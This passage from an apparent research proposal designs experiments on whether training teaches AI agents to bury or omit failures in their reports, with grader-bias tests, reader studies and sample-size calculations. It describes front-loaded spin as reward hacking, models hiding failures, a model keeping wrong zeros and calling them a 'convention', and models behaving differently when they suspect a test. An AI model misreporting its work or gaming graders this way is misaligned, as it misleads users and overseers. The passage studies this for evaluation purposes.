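The next test shows whether graders reward front-loading. It compares two versions of a report, which should differ only in the order of their sentences, unlike the paired abstracts that Yun and colleagues used. Each sentence has to make sense in any position, so "It also loads faster" would have to become "The page loads faster than before."

A grader might prefer one order because it likes to see the main result first, whether good or bad. To separate this from a preference for good news, the evaluator needs a second report with the results reversed, in which the page meets its loading target but misses both minor ones. Scores out of 10 might look like this:

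| | Main result first | Main result last |
|---|---|---|
| Main target met, minor targets missed | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Main target missed, minor targets met | 5.0 | 5.6 |

This grader gives higher scores when a good main result comes first or a bad one comes last. Putting good news first raises the score by 0.5 points on average, while putting the main result first lowers it by 0.1. A grader that simply rewarded an early main result would give higher scores in the left-hand column of both rows.

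The grader should score each version separately, once with the agent's log and once without it. If possible, the test should use the grader from training, because another grader may score the same versions differently.

The order in which the scoring instructions list the possible scores can also bias a grader. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave graders a list of five possible scores, each with a description, and rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased grader would choose the score in each position 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the one listed first 12%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose the score listed first 28% of the time and the one listed last 17%.

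An evaluator can reduce this problem by averaging scores over several random orders of the list. Xu and colleagues found that, for the graders that benefited from averaging, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. The evaluator should score both versions of a report using the same set of shuffled lists.

### Giving readers the opening or the whole report

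The last test measures how the order affects readers. The evaluator presents a report of a failed job in the same two orders and randomly assigns readers to four groups. For each order, one group sees only the opening, perhaps the first 50 words, and another sees the whole report. All readers say whether the job met its main target and rate how well it went from 0 to 10.

Readers who see only the opening will almost certainly give different answers depending on the order, since one group never sees the failure. The more useful result is how much the order affects people who have the whole report. Suppose the average ratings were:

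| | Failure first | Failure last |
|---|---|---|
| Opening only | 4 | 8 |
| Whole report | 4 | 5 |

Putting the failure last raises the rating by 4 points among people who see only the opening and by 1 point among those who have the whole report, so having the full text removes three-quarters of the effect. The whole-report readers should be free to skim, as they would at work, because forcing them to read every line would hide the harm of burying the failure.

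A language model can run a cheap version of this test first. The evaluator would give it the opening, then the whole report, and ask each time whether the job met its main target, as in the partial-text method of *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*. That study suggests that human editors ask whether a reader can clearly recognise the primary result in the conclusions. For an agent's report, the equivalent question is whether a reader can recognise the main result in the opening.

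SPIIN's results can help estimate how many readers the test would need. SPIIN found a difference of 0.71 points between two groups of 150 clinicians, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. That interval is 1.28 points wide and covers about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error was about 0.33 points. With groups of that size, this implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points.

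The usual formula for comparing two groups is:

readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is as large as assumed. With a standard deviation of 2.8 and a difference of 0.71, a trial needs about 250 readers per group. A trial with 150 per group, like SPIIN, would detect a true difference of that size a little under 60% of the time.

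A sample of 250 readers per group is enough to compare the two orders among people who read the whole report. Showing that the effect of order is 0.71 points larger for people who see only the opening requires about 500 readers in each of the four groups. If the effect of order were half the effect of spin in SPIIN, even the simple comparison would need about 1,000 readers per group. A smaller effect is plausible because SPIIN changed much more than the order.

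### What different results would mean

| Placement gap after training | Graders | Readers of the whole report | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Favour good news first | Overrate failed jobs when the failure comes last | Training has taught front-loaded spin that works as reward hacking |
| Larger | Favour good news first | Judge failed jobs correctly in either order | The model has learned the habit, but it misleads only people who stop early |
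| Larger | Show no preference | Either result | The cause lies elsewhere, such as a wrong rule learned from successful jobs, or the training grader had different preferences |
| Large before training and no larger afterwards | Either result | Overrate failed jobs when the failure comes last | The model probably imitates spin in human writing |
| Small before and after | Favour good news first | Either result | The preference was too weak to affect training, or something else outweighed it |
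| Unchanged, with both positions lower | Either result | Either result | The model has learned to summarise first |
| Smaller, with more reports omitting the failure | Either result | Overrate failed jobs | The model has moved from burying failures to omitting them |

The top row would support the hypothesis most strongly, but it would still be worth training the second copy of the model with a grader that checks the log. Even if graders favour good news first, the model may have learned to write that way for another reason.

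### What could distort the results

Training may lengthen or shorten a model's reports, which changes relative position. If a model kept its opening the same but doubled the length of its reports by adding detail at the end, a gap of 0.36 would fall to 0.18, even though readers would still reach the failure after the same number of words. Fortune (2026) reports that human graders rewarded longer answers because they looked more thorough, and that developers then often pushed models to be concise because long answers cost more. Evaluators should therefore record position in words as well as relative position.

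The type of document also affects where results appear. A description of a code change usually starts with what the programmer changed, while a status report usually starts with whether the work is finished. If a model switched from one type to the other after training, failures might appear earlier or later just because the document type changed. The evaluator can ask for each type by name and calculate a separate gap for each, because a late result may not mean the same thing in both.

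A model can look better by omitting failures if the evaluator leaves the omissions out of the average position. Suppose that before training a model disclosed all 100 failures, 80 at position 0.2 and 20 at position 0.9, for an average of 0.34. If it stopped disclosing the 20 late ones after training, the average would fall to 0.20. Giving each omitted failure a position of 1, as if it came after the last word, would make the average 0.36. The evaluator should still report the number of omissions separately, since an omission is worse than a late disclosure.

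Raters who know the hypothesis may look harder for bad news near the end, or overrate the importance of a cheerful opening. Raters should therefore label the sentences in shuffled order, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. Readers in the last test should not know its purpose either, just as the clinicians in SPIIN did not know the study's hypothesis. Each reader should also see only one report, because two versions of the same report would make the purpose obvious.

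A model might recognise the test and write more candidly than usual. Anthropic reports that in 43% of its audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction.

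Testing can change where a model puts good and bad news, and the direction of the change is hard to predict. If a model responds as though it is in an honesty test, it might put the failure first, which would make the measured gap too small. If it responds as though an ordinary training grader will score it, it might present its work in whatever way graders had rewarded, and the gap could be larger than in everyday use. The presentation habits in Mythos 5 became rarer when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use.

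An evaluator can reduce both problems by building records from real sessions. This made Mythos 5 less likely to suspect a test, though it still suspected one more often than in real use. A developer with access to the model's internal activity could also suppress the parts associated with tests or graders and measure the gap again. If the gap changed substantially, the original result would be a poor guide to the model's reports to ordinary users.

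The hardest problem arises if developers train models on the placement score, because a model could then earn a good score by opening with the failure but describing it so mildly that few readers notice. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 a script that counted missing ages as zero, Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called this a "convention", though it mentioned that they lowered the results. A score based only on position would miss this difference in wording.

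Greenblatt expects fairly quick improvement in the misbehaviour that is easiest to notice and measure, but doubts that commercial pressure alone will fix the rest. Scoring placement could therefore reduce front-loading while leaving readers just as badly informed. To avoid this, developers should keep the placement score out of training and give the reader test the most weight, because what people believe after reading a report matters more than where it mentions the failure.
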